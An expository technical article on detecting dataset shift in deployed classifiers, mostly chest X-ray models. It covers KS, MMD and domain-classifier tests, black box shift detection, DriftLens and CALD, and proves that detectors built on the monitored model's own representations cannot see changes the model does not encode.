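# Dataset shift detectors that reuse the monitored model's own representations, and what they miss

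## What is a dataset shift detector?

A dataset shift detector is a program that compares the inputs a machine-learning model now receives with inputs from an earlier period, usually the data its developers used to train or validate it. It raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Such a difference, called dataset shift, can arise when a hospital replaces its scanners, a population ages or a new disease appears, and the model may then be less accurate than when its developers tested it. Most detectors turn each input into a shorter list of numbers and compare those lists. Very often the numbers come from the model being monitored. This requires little extra computation and often works well, but the detector can then find only changes that affect what the model computes.

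### Why monitor without labels?

The direct way to learn whether a model still works is to compare its predictions with the correct answers, called labels. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) gives three reasons why labels may be of little help after deployment for a model such as a classifier that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. The confirmed diagnosis can arrive days, weeks or months after the image. Paying people to label new images can cost too much. Software that extracts labels from written reports can also make mistakes when the patients change.

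Hospitals get some of their labels from radiologists checking each other's work. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, published in 2026, points out that these audits stop once software reports normal X-rays on its own. It suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the images the software classifies as normal.

Even when labels arrive, they may arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates an alarm that fires when a classifier's precision falls more than 5% below its baseline. The alarm fired soon after the decline began when labels were instant, but when labels were a month late it never fired in the test window of about five weeks. This result follows almost directly from the delay, since only the first few days' labels arrive before the window closes, but real deployments with slow labels face the same delay.

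Monitoring therefore relies on the inputs and the model's outputs, which are available immediately. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study of monitoring for chest X-ray software, uses both as surrogates for drift. Surrogates can mislead. When COVID-19 reached the Ontario hospitals that Kore and colleagues studied, their detector raised an alarm (with some delay), but the classifier's average performance barely changed. An alarm is a reason to investigate but does not establish that the model has become less accurate.

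### Three kinds of shift

Researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint probability distribution $p(x, y)$ changes, where $x$ is an image and $y$ is its true label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the relation of label to input, stays the same. This can happen when the hospital buys a new scanner that produces brighter images, or starts to serve an older population. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) calls the first case acquisition shift and the second population shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) counts both as covariate shift. In either case, the model may receive many images of a kind that was rare in its training data.

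In label shift, the class proportions $p(y)$ change while $p(x \mid y)$, the appearance of each class, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) motivate this definition in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* by noting that diseases cause symptoms. A winter outbreak, for example, changes how many people have pneumonia without changing what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. In medicine, label shift is usually called prevalence shift. Label shift can make a good classifier's probabilities wrong. Suppose a certain haze on the image is ten times as common among patients with pneumonia as among the rest. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the haze a 53% chance of having pneumonia. If the outbreak raises the share to 30%, the chance rises to 81%, but a classifier fitted before the outbreak will still output about 53%. Label shift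 normally changes $p(x)$ too, because a different mix of classes produces a different mix of images, so there is a change that a detector without labels can look for.

Concept drift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. For example, the hospital might adopt new diagnostic criteria, so that an image that counted as pneumonia last year now counts as something else. Castro and colleagues call this case annotation shift. If the images stay the same, no detector that works from unlabelled inputs can find the change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states this limit explicitly, and Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, leave concept drift out of their study for the same reason.

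Real events seldom fit only one definition of shift. COVID-19 brought a pattern of lung findings that had been uncommon before March 2020, while public health policy reduced visits for other diseases.

### Batches and single inputs

Detectors come in two kinds. A batch test checks whether a batch of new inputs comes from the same distribution as a reference batch. A single-input score measures how unfamiliar one input looks. Its main use is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags individual inputs unlike the training data. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the DataEval software toolkit, recommends using both.

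Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, consider a model validated on a mixed population and then used mostly on one subgroup of it. Every new image resembles images in the reference data and only the proportions have changed, so scoring images one by one does not reveal the shift. Batch statistics can fail in the opposite case, because five bizarre images in a batch of a thousand may hardly change them, though the model could be badly wrong on all five.

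### How the batch tests work

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. The detector passes each input $x$ through a function $\phi$ to get its representation $\phi(x)$, which may be a few numbers or many. It then runs a statistical test on the two sets of representations, with the null hypothesis that both batches come from the same distribution. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is below a significance level $\alpha$, usually 0.05. Three tests are commonly used for this.

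The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time. In its commonest use here the numbers are the softmax output, the vector of class probabilities that a classifier produces for an input. The procedure for a classifier with $K$ classes is as follows:

1. Collect the softmax outputs for the reference batch and the new batch.
2. For each class, compute the cumulative distribution of its probability in each batch: for every value $z$, the share of images with a probability at or below $z$.
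3. Take the largest vertical gap between the two curves, $Z = \sup_z |F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|$, and convert it to a p-value.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the $K$ p-values is below $\alpha / K$.

With 200 images in each batch, a single KS test needs a gap of about 0.14 to reach the 5% level. With 2,000 in each, it needs about 0.04. The division by $K$ in the last step is the Bonferroni correction. Without it, a classifier with ten classes would have ten chances of a false alarm per batch. The correction is conservative when the tests overlap, and for the pneumonia classifier they overlap completely because the probabilities of "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" sum to one. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt observe that the true false alarm rate is then at most $\alpha/2$, which reduces the test's power. To correct this, they compare random splits of the reference data with each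 other 100 times and use the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values as the threshold. A batch test on the monitored model's own outputs is called black box shift detection (BBSD).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the coordinates of a representation together. That matters when each coordinate keeps its old distribution but the relation between coordinates changes, as when noise that used to be independent across a sensor's channels becomes correlated. Separate KS tests can miss such a change altogether. MMD relies on a kernel $\kappa$, a function that measures the similarity of two representations. The usual choice is $\kappa(z, \tilde z) = \exp(-\lVert z - \tilde z \rVert^2 / \sigma)$, which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Rabanser and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. For $m$ reference representations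 $z_i$ and $n$ new ones $z'_j$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \kappa(z_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \kappa(z'_i, z'_j) - \frac{2}{mn} \sum_{i,j} \kappa(z_i, z'_j).$$

The first term is the average similarity within the reference batch, the second is the average similarity within the new batch, and the third is twice the average similarity between the two batches. If both batches come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal apart from noise, and the total is near zero. If the batches occupy different regions, the similarity between them drops and the total rises.

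A detector can use a permutation test to decide whether the statistic is large enough to signal a shift, without any theory about the statistic's distribution. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, use a fast approximation to MMD on chest X-rays. They pool 200 reference images with 200 new ones, shuffle them into two groups of 200, and recompute the statistic. They do this 999 times. If $b$ of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(1+b)/1000$, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The exact form of MMD compares every pair of points, so its running time grows with the square of the batch size.

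The third test trains a new classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell old inputs from new ones. The classifier trains on half of each batch, and its accuracy is measured on the other half. If nothing has shifted, accuracy on equal numbers of old and new images should be near 50%. A binomial test checks whether the difference from 50% is more than chance. With 200 held-out images, 115 correct answers pass the 5% level and 110 do not. Given raw images, a domain classifier learns its own features and needs nothing from the monitored model. However, the method requires more computation because every new batch needs a new classifier, and Roschewitz and colleagues leave it out of their comparison for that reason.

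### Single-input scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced it to flag unfamiliar inputs, on the reasoning that a classifier tends to be less confident about them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still describes it as a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

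Two other scores use the embedding, the vector of activations at an inner layer of the network, usually the last one before the output. For the Mahalanobis distance, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies to this purpose, one computes the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then takes the squared distance to the closest class,

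$$\min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix makes distance count for more in directions where embeddings vary little. The full method also perturbs the input slightly and combines scores from several layers.

The nearest-neighbour score does not assume that each class forms a single cluster. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every embedding to length one and measures the distance from the new input to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training embeddings. It treats the input as unfamiliar if that distance exceeds a threshold. According to DataEval's documentation, the score inherits the weaknesses of the network that produced the embeddings.

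### How researchers measure detectors

The main measure of a batch test is its detection rate, or power, which is the share of shifted batches that trigger an alarm. Researchers estimate it by drawing many batches with a known shift (Roschewitz and colleagues draw 200 for each setting) and counting the alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of tests that trigger an alarm when both batches come from the reference distribution. It should be about 5% at $\alpha = 0.05$, so a test with a detection rate of 5% flags shifted batches no more often than unshifted ones.

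Single-input scores need a threshold, and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. (The same measure serves for diagnostic accuracy, with sick and healthy patients in place of unfamiliar and familiar inputs, and many papers on monitoring report both.)

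FPR@95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of the positives. In most OOD papers the positives are the familiar inputs, so an FPR@95 of 40% means a detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts 40% of unfamiliar ones. Lower is better. Papers that treat the unfamiliar inputs as the positives use the same name for a different quantity.

### What should the detector compare?

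Rabanser and colleagues list the choice of representation as the first design decision, ahead of the choice of test. The softmax output and the embedding, two of the four main candidates, both come from the monitored model. The softmax output has one number per class, so the pneumonia classifier's output is two numbers that sum to one. The embedding is much richer. The chest X-ray networks that Badea and colleagues monitored produce 1,024 numbers per image at the last layer before the output.

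An independent encoder is a network that turns inputs into embeddings but was not trained on the monitored model's task. Kore and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, here to 512 numbers, and then reconstructs it. Roschewitz and colleagues used self-supervised encoders, which learn without human labels, for example by matching altered copies of the same image. The last candidate is the raw input, which discards nothing, but a test may then need far more data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that higher dimensionality raises sample requirements and can reduce a test's power.

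Suppose the hospital's new scanner adds a faint texture to every X-ray, and the pneumonia classifier cancels that texture out before its last layer. The raw pixels have changed, and an independent encoder may or may not respond to the texture, depending on its training. But the classifier's embeddings and softmax outputs are the same as before, so a batch test on them will raise an alarm no more often than it would with the old scanner.

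## Why build the detector from the monitored model?

A test on the pneumonia classifier's own outputs would miss the scanner's texture, but it is still useful for detecting other shifts. Under label shift, a change in the class proportions provably changes the classifier's predictions. In a benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues, tests on softmax outputs detected more shifts than tests on any other representation.

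### The guarantee for label shift

Lipton and colleagues proved that, under label shift, the class proportions change if and only if the distribution of the classifier's predictions changes. Write $p$ for the old distribution, $q$ for the new one, and $\hat y = f(x)$ for the class that the classifier $f$ predicts. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The shift is a label shift, so $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$.
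2. Every class in the new data also occurs in the old data.
3. The classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. Written as rates, its entry $M_{ij} = p(\hat y = i \mid y = j)$ is the share of class $j$ that the classifier labels as class $i$.

The classifier is fixed, so its prediction depends on the true class only through the image. If the images within each class look the same as before, the classifier must also make the same mistakes on them at the same rates:

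$$q(\hat y \mid y) = p(\hat y \mid y).$$

The overall share of each prediction is the average of these rates, weighted by the class proportions. The old and new shares are therefore

$$p(\hat y = i) = \sum_j M_{ij}\, p(y = j), \qquad q(\hat y = i) = \sum_j M_{ij}\, q(y = j).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives, in vector form,

$$q(\hat y) - p(\hat y) = M \, [\, q(y) - p(y) \,].$$

If the class proportions have not changed, the right-hand side is zero, so the predictions have not changed either. Conversely, if the predictions have not changed, the class proportions have not changed, because an invertible matrix sends only the zero vector to zero.

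Suppose the pneumonia classifier flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who do not. If a share $\pi$ of patients has pneumonia, the classifier flags $0.8\pi + 0.1(1 - \pi) = 0.1 + 0.7\pi$ of all patients. It flags 17% of patients when prevalence is 10%, and 31% when the winter outbreak raises prevalence to 30%. A hospital that sees the flagged share reach 31% can therefore subtract 0.1 and divide by 0.7 to recover the prevalence of 30% without new labels. This works even if the classifier is not very good. At the old prevalence, more than half of the patients this one flags do not have pneumonia.

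The classifier still has to separate the classes. One that flags 40% of the sick and 40% of the healthy will flag 40% of patients whatever the prevalence. With more classes, the failure can be less obvious. If a classifier cannot distinguish viral from bacterial pneumonia, two columns of its confusion matrix are identical, and viral cases can replace bacterial ones without changing the distribution of its predictions.

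Even when the matrix is invertible, the guarantee applies to whole distributions, and a test on a finite batch can miss a shift. In the example, a rise of 20 percentage points in prevalence moves the flagged share by 14 points. For a classifier that flags 50% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, the same rise moves it by only 2 points, and a test would need roughly fifty times as many images to detect it. Lipton and colleagues' error bound for the estimated class ratios likewise grows with $1/\sigma_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how close the confusion matrix is to being non-invertible. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt prove a matching result for detection by constructing label shifts that become harder to detect as the classifier gets worse. On real datasets, the test's power also fell as they replaced more of a classifier's predictions with random ones.

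Lipton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing some of the fives and running a KS test on the outputs of a small network. With no fives removed, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. With half of them removed, it had more power than a kernel test on the raw pixels and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels.

### What fails when the shift is not label shift

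The first step of the proof, $q(\hat y \mid y) = p(\hat y \mid y)$, can fail if the images within a class change, because the classifier's error rates may change too.

Imagine that the outbreak triples prevalence from 10% to 30% in the same week that the hospital installs a scanner on which pneumonia is harder to see. If the classifier now flags only a third of the sick, and still 10% of the healthy, it flags $0.3 \times 0.33 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 17\%$ of patients, exactly as before. The hospital has three times as many pneumonia patients and the classifier misses two thirds of them, but the share of positive predictions has not moved. (A KS test on the full softmax output might still raise an alarm, because the probabilities can change while the share above the threshold stays the same.)

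The opposite error is also possible. If prevalence stays at 10% but the scanner makes the classifier flag 20% of healthy patients, the flagged share rises to 26%. The formula would then give a prevalence of 23%, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that there was an outbreak.

The alarm would still be correct in that case, because a fixed classifier that receives the same distribution of inputs must produce the same distribution of predictions. A real change in the predictions therefore always means a real change in the inputs. Lipton and colleagues state this as a separate proposition, which needs none of the three assumptions, and note that the converse is false in general. Outside label shift, then, the absence of an alarm doesn't guarantee that the inputs are unchanged.

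They also suggest checking whether label shift is a fair description by reweighting the old inputs to match the estimated new class proportions, then using a kernel to compare them with the new inputs. If only the class proportions have changed, the remaining difference should be about as large as sampling error. But this comparison also needs a representation, and it can miss whatever the representation leaves out.

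### The benchmark

How well does BBSD work when nothing guarantees that it will? *Failing Loudly* tested this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Rabanser and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on each and then altered the test images in several ways:

- adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100
- rotating, moving and enlarging the images, at three strengths
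- making adversarial changes, which alter the pixels slightly so that the classifier errs
- removing some or all of the images of one class
- combining changed class proportions with altered images

For most of these shifts, they ran tests with 10%, 50% and 100% of the images affected. They repeated each test on five random splits of the data, with up to 10,000 new images and a significance level of 5%.

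They compared eight representations. Four reduced the pixels to 32 numbers per image: principal components, random projections, and autoencoders with and without training. The others were the raw pixels, the softmax output, the predicted class alone, and the output of a domain classifier. The table gives the share of shifts detected with each representation. The first three columns use a separate test on each coordinate with a Bonferroni correction, except in the last two rows, where they use a single test suited to that output. The fourth column uses MMD.

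| Representation | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax output | 47% | 70% | 79% | 50% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% | 55% |
| Principal components | 36% | 54% | 63% | 55% |
| Random projection | 27% | 55% | 68% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 77% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 69% | 59% |
| Predicted class only | 22% | 46% | 57% | – |
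| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% | – |

With separate tests, softmax outputs performed best at every batch size, and at 1,000 images they led by 14 points or more. Part of their advantage over raw pixels may come from the correction for multiple tests, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and a softmax output has ten. The correction cannot explain all of it, because 32 principal components did no better than the raw pixels.

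The result is more mixed than its usual summary suggests. At 10,000 images, softmax outputs led an untrained autoencoder by only two points, and with MMD they came last. The benchmark therefore supports using softmax outputs with KS tests, particularly for batches of moderate size, but does not show that they are the better representation regardless of the test.

Detection rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the shift. At 1,000 images, KS tests on softmax outputs detected 97% of the strongest image transformations and 83% of the adversarial shifts. They detected only 10% of the shifts with the weakest noise, at both 1,000 and 10,000 images, which is not far above the false alarm rate. An untrained autoencoder with MMD detected 7% of these weak-noise shifts at 1,000 images, so the failure was not specific to the classifier's outputs.

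Removed classes were also difficult, with 40% detected at 1,000 images and 70% at 10,000, even though removing images of one class is exactly the label shift that the theorem covers. The batches were probably too small. Removing a tenth of one class out of ten lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%, a drop of 0.9 percentage points. With 10,000 images in each batch and a correction for ten tests, the KS test requires a gap of about 2.4 points.

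The advantage of softmax outputs also doesn't extend to every kind of data. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt ran a similar comparison on 21 tabular datasets, with a random forest as the monitored model. At 1,000 rows, KS tests on the raw columns were correct in 69% of cases, compared with 54% for KS tests on the model's predicted probabilities. Tests on the predicted probabilities did better when class proportions had changed. For example, when the shift removed part of the largest class, they detected 23% of cases, compared with 11% for tests on the raw columns. But when the shift kept only a share of the rows, chosen for being close to the smallest class, tests on the predicted probabilities detected 44% of cases and tests on the raw columns detected all of them. The datasets had between 5 and 370 columns, far fewer dimensions than raw-input tests have to handle on images.

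The benchmark is still in use. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift in e-commerce, tests a new method on the same image transformations, adversarial changes and removed classes.

### The assumption behind reuse

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that their approach can miss some shifts. Every representation that has fewer dimensions than the input maps many inputs to the same point, so it is "trivial to construct pathological cases" in which the distribution of the inputs shifts but that of the representation does not. They speculated that such shifts "may be exceedingly unlikely" without an adversary, and they did not offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

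This guess has some merit, because a new scanner or patient population usually changes many properties of an image at once, and a detector needs only one of them to affect the representation. But the benchmark could not test it. Its shifts were mostly generic corruptions and changed class proportions, which the researchers chose without regard to what the classifier had learned to encode. The adversarial shifts could not test it either, because they were meant to change the classifier's predictions, and a detector that monitors those predictions was well placed to find them. An adversary who wanted to evade the detector would instead change the image while keeping the outputs fixed.

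The practical case for reuse depends on this assumption, and later experiments have tested it directly.

### Cost and relevance

A detector built on an independent encoder needs a second network, which someone has to choose, maintain and run on every input. A detector built on the monitored model only has to store numbers the model already computes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that owners of older classifiers can turn them into shift detectors. Lipton and colleagues note that using a deployed classifier saves labelled data, because nobody has to set any aside to train a new one.

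Reusing the model can also reduce irrelevant alarms. If a hospital changes the typeface of the date on its X-rays and this doesn't affect the classifier's outputs, a test on those outputs will not raise an alarm, but a test on the pixels might. Such changes may not always be harmless, however. Reuse also doesn't prevent every needless alarm, because a model's outputs can change while its accuracy stays the same, for example when it becomes slightly less confident in predictions that remain correct.

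In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) study shift detection for tabular foundation models, which read a labelled table as context and predict new rows without further training. They argue that tests which compare distributions without regard to labels are bound to react to benign shifts. Their detector, CALD, instead uses a small labelled set of old rows, called the anchor, together with the new batch. It briefly retrains the monitored model's decoder, the part that turns internal representations into predictions, to get the anchor right while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new batch.

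If the new rows resemble the old ones, the two aims conflict and the anchor error stays high. If the new rows occupy a different region of the model's representation, the decoder can satisfy both aims and the anchor error falls further. CALD raises an alarm when the anchor error is unusually low compared with earlier runs on unshifted batches.

On 14 datasets, CALD matched or outperformed 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on benign ones. The theory behind it is weaker than these results, because its main theorem covers only extreme shifts and the theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. CALD retrains only the decoder, so the new rows can affect its result only through the representation the rest of the model produces for them.

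### DriftLens, a current example

Detectors built from the monitored model are now common. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes softmax outputs as compact proxies for a model's decision process and gives the example of applying BBSD to 14 disease probabilities from chest X-rays. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) runs its tests on the layer just before a classifier's output.

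One of the most thoroughly tested is DriftLens, which Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025) present in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*. (They use "concept drift" for any dataset shift.) It works as follows:

1. Pass the training data through the monitored classifier, collect the embeddings and reduce them with principal component analysis, usually to 150 numbers each.
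2. Store the mean $\mu_b$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_b$ of the result, for the data as a whole and for each predicted class.
3. Draw 10,000 random windows from held-out data, measure the distance of each from the stored values, discard the largest 1% and use the largest remaining distance as the threshold.
4. For each new window of inputs, compute the mean $\mu_w$ and covariance $\Sigma_w$ in the same way, and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds the threshold.

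The distance is the Fréchet distance between two normal distributions,

$$\lVert \mu_b - \mu_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_b + \Sigma_w - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_b \Sigma_w}\right).$$

In one dimension, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Changes that leave the means and covariances the same don't affect it. DriftLens is fast because it never has to revisit the old data. It took at most 0.2 seconds per window on a laptop, even with 500,000 reference inputs. This excludes the time to compute the embeddings, which the classifier produces anyway.

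The distances for each predicted class help explain an alarm. Greco and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of forests, glaciers, mountains, buildings and streets, and then added pictures of the sea. The distances rose most for "glacier" and "mountain" and hardly at all for "forest". The classifier was probably labeling the sea pictures as "glacier" or "mountain".

The DriftLens evaluation covered 17 combinations of classifier and shift in text, images and speech. In 13, the shift was a class absent from training. One blurred the images, and three changed the subgroups within each class. In one of these three, every nurse in the training biographies was a woman and everyone else was a man, and the new data reversed this. DriftLens detected this shift very well, presumably because the classifier had learned to use gender, so its embeddings changed when gender did.

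DriftLens outperformed four established tests, including KS and MMD, in 15 of the 17 cases. All five methods used embeddings from the same classifier, so the results show that DriftLens makes better use of those embeddings, but not whether another representation would work better.

The speech results are the least impressive. The classifier distinguished men's voices from women's, and the shift was the appearance of new English accents. An earlier version of the study, *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024), gives the detection rates for windows of 1,000 recordings. When 5% of the recordings had a new accent, DriftLens raised an alarm in 19% of windows, compared with 98% for one of the text classifiers when 5% of news articles came from a new topic. The four rival tests were useless on speech because they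 raised an alarm in every window, shifted or not. DriftLens may have found the accent shift so much harder to detect because a classifier can separate men's voices from women's without encoding much about accent, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

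## Why can the detector not see a change the model does not encode?

The accent experiment does not establish the cause, but a proof covers the extreme case, in which a shift leaves the distribution of the representation unchanged. No test on that representation can then do better than chance. If the model encodes the changed feature weakly, a test can still find the change, but it may need hundreds of times as many inputs.

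### The data-processing inequality

Let $P$ be the distribution of the old inputs and $Q$ the distribution of the new ones. The detector receives $\phi(X)$ instead of the input $X$, so it can only compare $P_\phi$ with $Q_\phi$, the distributions of $\phi(X)$ when $X$ comes from $P$ and from $Q$.

A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_E |P(E) - Q(E)|,$$

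which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event $E$. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

Every event for the representation is also an event for the input. For example, "the classifier gives pneumonia a probability above 0.9" is true of some images and false of the rest, so it picks out a set of images. In general, if $B$ is a set of representations and $\phi^{-1}(B)$ is the set of inputs that $\phi$ maps into $B$, then $P_\phi(B) = P(\phi^{-1}(B))$, and likewise for $Q$. The distance between $P_\phi$ and $Q_\phi$ is therefore the largest gap over events of the form $\phi^{-1}(B)$, while the distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap over all events. A maximum over fewer events cannot be larger, so

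$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\phi, Q_\phi) \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. The inequality also holds for the other $f$-divergences, which compare distributions through the ratio of their probabilities and include the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It holds because the ratio at a representation $z$ is an average of the ratios at all the inputs that $\phi$ maps to $z$, and averaging evens out the differences among them.

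*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) proves a similar result for a distance based on classifiers. This distance is the most that the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can change from the old data to the new. Classifiers that use $\phi(X)$ are a subset of those that use $X$, so the distance measured on $\phi(X)$ cannot be larger than the distance measured on $X$.

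A $\phi$ that stretches its inputs can increase some distances, such as MMD with a fixed kernel and the Fréchet distance in DriftLens, because they depend on how far apart points lie. But both are zero when $P_\phi = Q_\phi$, so stretching cannot restore a difference that $\phi$ has removed.

In an example from Johansson and colleagues, the total variation distance falls from its maximum to zero. Each input is a point in a square. The old points are spread evenly over the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the new points over the lower-left and upper-right quarters. The two regions do not overlap, so the distance is 1 and a single new point is enough to reveal the shift. If $\phi$ keeps only the horizontal coordinate, old and new points are both spread evenly from left to right, so the distance is 0. Keeping only the vertical coordinate also gives 0, because the shift changed only the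 relation between the two coordinates.

### The limit on power

An alarm is itself an event, so the gap between a test's power and its false alarm rate $\alpha$ cannot exceed the total variation distance between what the test receives with and without a shift. For a batch of $n$ independent new inputs,

$$\text{power} \le \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P_\phi^n, Q_\phi^n) \le \alpha + n \, \mathrm{TV}(P_\phi, Q_\phi),$$

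where $P_\phi^n$ is the distribution of a whole batch of $n$ representations. The reference batch drops out because its distribution is the same either way. For the second inequality, one can pair each new representation with an old one so that the two differ with probability $\mathrm{TV}(P_\phi, Q_\phi)$. The chance that at least one of the $n$ pairs differs is then at most $n$ times as large.

If $P_\phi = Q_\phi$, the gap is zero and the power equals $\alpha$. A test at the 5% level will raise an alarm on 5% of shifted batches, regardless of batch size. This applies to KS tests, MMD, DriftLens, a domain classifier trained on embeddings and any future test based on $\phi(x)$. A score computed from a single input's $\phi(x)$ also has the same distribution on old and new images, so its AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5.

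The bound is also useful when the distance is small but not zero. If the new scanner's texture alters the representation of only one image in 10,000, the distance is at most 0.0001. Any test at the 5% level on a batch of 1,000 images then has at most 15% power.

All this assumes that the detector receives only $\phi(X)$. A detector that also receives labels or the scanner's serial number may find a change that $\phi(X)$ does not encode.

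### A shift that cancels out

Suppose $\phi$ is a linear map that replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average, and the scanner's texture brightens one pixel in each pair by 5 and darkens the other by 5. A pair with values 100 and 104 becomes 105 and 99, and the average is 102 in both cases. Every image therefore has the same representation with or without the texture, and this would still be true if the texture were ten times as strong.

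Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe the general case. If a matrix $W$ maps a direction $z$ to zero, then for any amount $\lambda$,

$$W(x + \lambda z) = Wx + \lambda Wz = Wx.$$

The directions that $W$ maps to zero make up its null space. A matrix that maps $K$ numbers to $M$ numbers, where $M$ is smaller than $K$, has a null space of at least $K - M$ dimensions. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, so a linear map from it to 1,024 numbers sends at least 49,152 independent directions to zero.

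In a network whose layers simply follow one another, two inputs produce the same output if their activations at some layer differ only by a vector in the next layer's null space. Because neural networks apply nonlinear functions between layers, the pixel changes that have no effect can vary from image to image. Cook and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that if a later layer maps one input to zero, adding that input to another leaves the output unchanged. This is not true in general, because a nonlinear function of a sum need not equal the sum of the function's values.

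### Features the model encodes weakly

A representation may also retain a trace of the changed feature. Consider a representation that is a single number, and a shift that moves its mean by $\delta$ standard deviations. With $n$ inputs in each batch, the difference between the two sample means has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds 1.960 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.842 standard errors larger. Setting $\delta = (1.960 + 0.842)\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

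$$n = \frac{2\,(1.960 + 0.842)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}.$$

This is the usual textbook formula. *Statistical primer*, a 2018 guide for medical researchers, gives it in the same form. Lehr's *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared* (1992) rounds the constant to 16 as a rule of thumb. The table applies the formula to a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Images needed per batch | Time to collect the new batch |
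|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 hours |
| 0.5 | 63 | 8 hours |
| 0.2 | 393 | 2 days |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 8 days |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 1 month |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 2 years |

(The formula uses a normal approximation. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends an exact calculation for groups smaller than about 30, which gives slightly larger numbers.)

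How easily a test detects a shift depends on the shift's size relative to the spread of the representation. A network that only multiplied the texture by 0.05 would not make the shift harder to detect, because the spread would shrink by the same factor. Detection becomes harder when other features also affect the same number. Suppose that $\phi(x) = 0.05\,t + u$, where $t$ is the strength of the texture, $u$ is an independent mixture of other properties, such as the patient's size, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A shift of one standard deviation in $t$ moves $\phi(x)$ by only 0.05 standard deviations. A test on the texture itself would need 16 images per batch to detect this shift, while a test on $\phi(x)$ would need about 6,300.

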